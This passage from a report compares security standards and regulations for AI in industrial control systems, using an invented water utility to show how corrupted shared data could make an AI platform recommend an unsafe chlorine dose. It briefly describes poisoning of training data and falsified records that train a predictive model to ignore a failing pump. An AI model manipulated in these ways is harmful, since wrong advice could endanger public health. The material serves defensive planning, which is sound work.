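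- a warning if the supplier finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- clear limits on how the supplier may use, store and transmit the operator's data
- the ability to run on the operator's premises or without a continuous internet connection
- conditions for switching AI features on or off, with the operator in control

The warning about improper advice would be especially useful for a model that many utilities share, because one utility's discovery could protect the others. Ordinary vulnerability notices may not cover bad advice, since a model can give it without any flaw in its code.

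### Zones, conduits and security levels in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. Following it is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it. The operator first assesses the risks to the whole system and divides it into zones of equipment with common security needs, linked by conduits. It then examines in detail the threats, weaknesses and possible consequences for each zone and conduit.

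The standard calls for separating business computers from control equipment, and safety-related equipment from the rest. If the operator cannot separate the safety-related equipment, it has to treat the whole zone as safety-related. This could be expensive for a shared platform, because a minor reporting function in the same zone as a safety function would need the same protection.

Each zone and conduit has a target security level, which the standard defines by the attacker's means.

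| Level | Attack that the zone should withstand | Attacker's resources, skills and motivation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | Not specified |
| 2 | Deliberate attack by simple means | Few resources, general skills, low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means | Moderate resources, knowledge of control systems, moderate motivation |
| 4 | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means | Extensive resources, knowledge of control systems, high motivation |

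This approach suits deliberate attacks better than a failure rate does, for the reasons Brown and Cox gave. But even at a high security level, a wrong recommendation can travel through a permitted conduit, like the wrong weight in the aircraft example.

### A water utility with one AI platform

Suppose a water utility uses one AI platform for three functions. The platform schedules pumps for times when electricity is cheap, detects leaks from pressure and flow readings, and recommends how much chlorine to add to the water. All three functions share a data store, a model and a login system. The utility might draw its zones like this, with invented target levels:

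| Zone | Contents | Target level | Permitted traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing | Chlorine sensors, dosing controller, chemical pumps, control screen | 3 | Readings out through a data diode, nothing in |
| Pumping | Pump controllers, sensors for tank level, pressure and flow | 2 | Readings out, pump schedules in |
| AI platform | Data store, model, all three functions | 2 | Readings and approved updates in, schedules and reports out |
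| Business | Email, work orders, supplier's remote access | 1 | Reports in, approved updates out to the platform |

The pump controllers enforce their own limits on tank levels, so they reject any schedule that would empty a tank. The next table traces five compromises through this design.

| What the attacker controls | What the boundaries stop | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| An office computer | Direct access to pumping or dosing | Try to tamper with an update for the AI platform |
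| The whole AI platform | Commands to the dosing zone, and schedules that would empty a tank | Waste electricity, hide leaks, falsify the dosing advice |
| A leak-detection account | Access to the controllers in both control zones | Alter shared data that the dosing advice uses |
| A pump controller | Access to the dosing zone | Disrupt pumping and send false readings to the platform |
| A chlorine sensor | Nothing, because readings may leave the dosing zone | Mislead both the dosing controller and the platform |

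Because the platform's three functions are all in one zone, the boundaries around it do not stop one function from corrupting another's data. The utility could divide the platform into smaller zones with separate storage and permissions, so that a leak-detection account could not change water-quality records, but the shared model would still connect the functions.

The diode's drawback is that the platform cannot adjust the dose automatically and the supplier cannot repair the dosing controller over the network. If a technician brings updates on a laptop instead, the laptop becomes another way for an attacker to get in, and the utility has to account for it in the design.

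An operator can carry a wrong recommendation past the diode by hand. Suppose a storm washes organic matter into the river, and each cubic metre of water now uses up 1.2 grams of chlorine. The utility wants 0.5 grams to remain, to keep the water safe in the pipes. An attacker has altered the shared data, so the platform calculates as if the water used up only 0.5 grams:

Correct dose: 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 grams per cubic metre

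Recommended dose: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 gram per cubic metre

The operator reads the recommendation on the platform's screen and types 1.0 into the dosing controller. The controller accepts any dose from 0.5 to 2.5, so it raises no alarm. The water then uses up all the chlorine, leaving none to protect it in the pipes. An accidental error in the platform's data would have the same effect.

Narrower limits would not help much, because 1.0 gram is the correct dose on a normal day. A chlorine sensor just after the dosing point could reveal the problem if it were wired directly to the control room and set to sound an alarm below 0.2 grams. A manual test would also work, even if an attacker had tampered with the sensor. CISA's advice to put recommendations through an approval process would help only if the approver looked at the result of such a test.

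### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding and imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, these are systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One example in the Act's recitals is a system that monitors water pressure.

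The water utility's dosing advice might qualify because a failure could make people ill, but pump scheduling that only saves electricity probably would not. Both functions use the same model, so the supplier might have trouble meeting the duties for dosing without also applying them to scheduling. The usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469 raise a similar difficulty.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Suppliers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Suppliers may achieve this with redundancy, such as backups or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn in use, its supplier must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs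 for later learning.

The cybersecurity part requires systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers need measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. This list covers most of the model attacks described in the hospital section.

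Article 15 does not require zones, separate data stores or a particular kind of check. Where it refers to other systems, it mainly covers errors that reach the AI, not errors the AI passes on. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions the danger of relying too much on the AI's output. Suppliers of AI for critical infrastructure generally assess their own compliance, so the law does not guarantee that an outside body has examined the design.

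These duties were due to apply to critical infrastructure from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, it postponed them to 2 August 2028.

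### NIST's unfinished profile and overlays

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing two voluntary documents on AI security. One, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It gives each security outcome a proposed priority from 1 (highest) to 3.

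Megas and colleagues give top priority to mapping network traffic when securing AI systems. The maps would distinguish traffic from people, ordinary programs, AI tools and outside sources. They give the same priority to recording threats, tracking where data came from, and maintaining data quality so that mistakes do not spread from a system that supplies other processes. These are sensible places to start for a shared platform, but they give only priority 2 to limiting AI agents to the networks they need, even though mapping traffic does not block any of it.

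The draft also warns that if a model has a weakness, earlier versions may have it too, and that creating a resistant replacement may be difficult. An operator who keeps an old model as a fallback should therefore test it against the attack that disabled the new one. The draft covers only cybersecurity, which limits its use for accidents such as the misleading flight plan or the outdated target record.

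The comment period ended on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. The project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no later draft. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use instead of "AI".

The second project adapts NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, to particular uses of AI. NIST (2026) outlined the first of these adaptations, called overlays, for a workshop in January. One of the outline's two examples is predictive maintenance, in which a model uses sensor data to predict failures and issue work orders automatically. The model then learns from which repairs proved necessary. An attacker who could falsify repair records might train it to ignore a failing pump, though this is an inference from the design.

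The outline's advice on permissions is more specific than the profile's. It suggests giving separate identities to the programs that train, run and monitor the model, and limiting each program's account to particular data, model files and computing resources. In the water utility, this would keep someone who stole the monitoring program's account from altering the training data. The outline also includes threat modelling by developers, and analysing the impact of changes, because even a minor change in settings can significantly alter a model's behaviour.

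NIST lists system partitioning, process isolation, provenance and fail-safe procedures only as controls it might add. In the outline, NIST assumes that the AI system has a "moderate" impact on security. It reserves "high" for systems whose failure could cause severe harm, including loss of life. A chemical-dosing function could fall into that category and need stronger controls. NIST says it intends to revisit the assumption.

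NIST told organisations they could borrow as many or as few of the suggestions in its control overlays as applied to them. It originally aimed to release a public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but in January it gave a new target of April to June 2026 for the first drafts and 2027 for the final series. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only a concept paper and the January outline when it was updated on 20 October 2026.

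### ETSI EN 304 223

EN 304 223, from the European standards organisation ETSI, is a voluntary standard that sets basic security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of data and models. Organisations that claim to follow the standard must analyse threats, including AI-specific ones such as data poisoning, and repeat the analysis when they change the system's settings.

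The standard also requires organisations to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risks of granting them. Developers must keep separate environments for building and tuning models. These rules would help the water utility stop a test model from changing live data, but they do not require separate zones for pump scheduling and dosing advice. ETSI also recommends using independent security testers, who can find weaknesses before the system goes into service but do not check its daily recommendations.

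CISA lists an earlier version, ETSI TS 104 223, among the leading technical standards for AI security. It also cautions that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than OT. A water treatment plant, for example, may have to keep supplying water during repairs, when an office could usually take a server offline.

### How the documents compare

| Document | Scope | Binding? | Threat model | Effects between functions | Separation | Independent check |
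|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | AI in industrial control | No | Recommended | Partly, through a list of components that rely on the AI | Data pushed out of OT, one-way transfer to business networks | Recommends checking output with other sensors |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems | Only if a regulator or contract requires it | Required, as a risk assessment of each zone and conduit | Between zones, but not necessarily within one | Zones and controlled conduits | None specified for AI output |
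| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI | Yes, from December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Not by name, though Article 9 requires risk management | Resilience to errors from interaction with other systems | None specified | None specified |
| NIST profile (draft) | Cybersecurity and AI in any organisation | No | Recommends recording threats | Partly, through maps of data flows | Limits on network access | None specified for routine output |
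| NIST overlay (outline) | Predictive AI | No | Included for developers | Partly, through analysis of changes | Limited permissions, with partitioning only proposed | None specified |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI models and systems | No | Required by the standard | Partly, through risk assessment of permissions | Separate development environments, limited permissions | Recommends independent testers, not checks on each output |

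None of the six documents explicitly requires an organisation to trace one compromise through every function on a shared platform, as the threat model in the first section does. The FDA's medical device guidance comes closer with its multi-patient harm view.

The water utility could meet its need for separation mainly with IEC 62443, since the AI Act does not specify where to put boundaries. The joint guidance is more useful for checking the AI's advice, although its suggestion about other sensors is part of its advice on training. The utility would be better protected if it built these sensor checks into its procedures than if it only mentioned them in a course.

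### Guidance for old systems that cannot stop

Thapa and colleagues argue that existing frameworks, including the joint guidance, offer useful principles but little help with old equipment, continuous operation, supplier-controlled models and strict safety deadlines. They describe a "principle-to-procedure gap". A framework may call for monitoring or human oversight without explaining how staff should record evidence, escalate a decision, isolate a model or undo a change while the plant keeps running.

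They also point out that frameworks use different terms, require different evidence and divide responsibility differently. As a result, it may be unclear who can approve an update or order a return to manual control. The water utility's dosing engineer, security team and AI supplier could each assume another has that authority.

The criticism is fair, but the documents partly address it. CISA acknowledges that older equipment often lacks standard data formats and computing power. Its preferred data flow helps because an old controller can send readings out without accepting commands from the AI. CISA also suggests virtual controllers to speed up testing when engineers do not need to model physical effects. Virtual controllers could check whether a pump schedule has the right format, but a chlorine dose depends on chemistry, so the utility would also need tests with real water.

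IEC 62443 allows operators to compensate for equipment that cannot meet a requirement. If an old dosing controller cannot check passwords, for example, the utility can protect it with a locked room and a strictly controlled conduit. The draft by Megas and colleagues offers less help. Under software maintenance for AI systems, it recommends regular patches and otherwise states that standard cybersecurity practices apply, but it does not explain what an operator should do in the meantime if installing a patch would stop the water supply.

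CISA's advice to demand transparency and control from suppliers may also come too late for equipment a utility bought years ago. A small utility may have little bargaining power until the contract ends. If the supplier will not let the utility disable an AI feature, the utility could still block the feature's network connection, provided the rest of the equipment works without that connection.

General guidance cannot set the right threshold for every plant, but it could require each operator to write down who acts, what they do and how long it takes. Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until staff contain it. This includes the time people need to confirm an alarm and reach a decision, which a test of the detection software alone would miss.

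The utility can calculate how long staff have to respond. Suppose water flows past the chlorine sensor at 10 cubic metres a minute into a full 400-cubic-metre tank and leaves in the order it entered. Staff have 40 minutes before underdosed water reaches customers. If the alarm takes 5 minutes, a hand test 10, a call to the supervisor 5, and the decision and closing the outlet another 5, they contain the problem in 25 minutes. If the supervisor does not answer and the call takes 35 minutes, the total rises to 55 minutes and 150 cubic metres of underdosed water reach customers. Letting the operator on duty close the outlet would remove that delay and require no change to the old controller.
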